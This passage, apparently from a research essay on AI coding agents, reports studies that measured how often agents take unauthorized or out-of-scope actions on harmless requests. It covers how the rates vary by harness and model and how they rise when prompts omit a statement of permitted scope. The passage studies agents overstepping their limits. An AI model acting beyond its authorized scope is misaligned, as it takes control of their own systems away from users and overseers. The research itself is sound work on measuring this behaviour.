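Eight models are too few to establish a general relationship, and the judge sometimes reported violations that a human expert rejected. The tasks also put unusual pressure on the models, because no task had a permitted solution. Within those limits, the results don't support a simple rule such as Hendrycks's expectation that agents with weaker constraints will generally outperform those with stronger ones.

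A router that switches models but keeps the same harness may also do little to change this behaviour. Qu and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses and found unauthorized actions in 19.5 percent of 10,000 runs on harmless coding requests. Their method sought out situations likely to cause trouble, so this isn't a typical rate. The harness accounted for 56 percent of the variation they could explain, the model for 21 percent, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. GLM-5, for example, took unauthorized actions in 8.0 percent of runs in Claude Code and 57.2 percent in OpenHands.

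Instructions can matter just as much. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do, keeping them otherwise identical. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1 percent. An orchestrator that omits such a statement when delegating could cause the same change in a subagent it chose for its good record.
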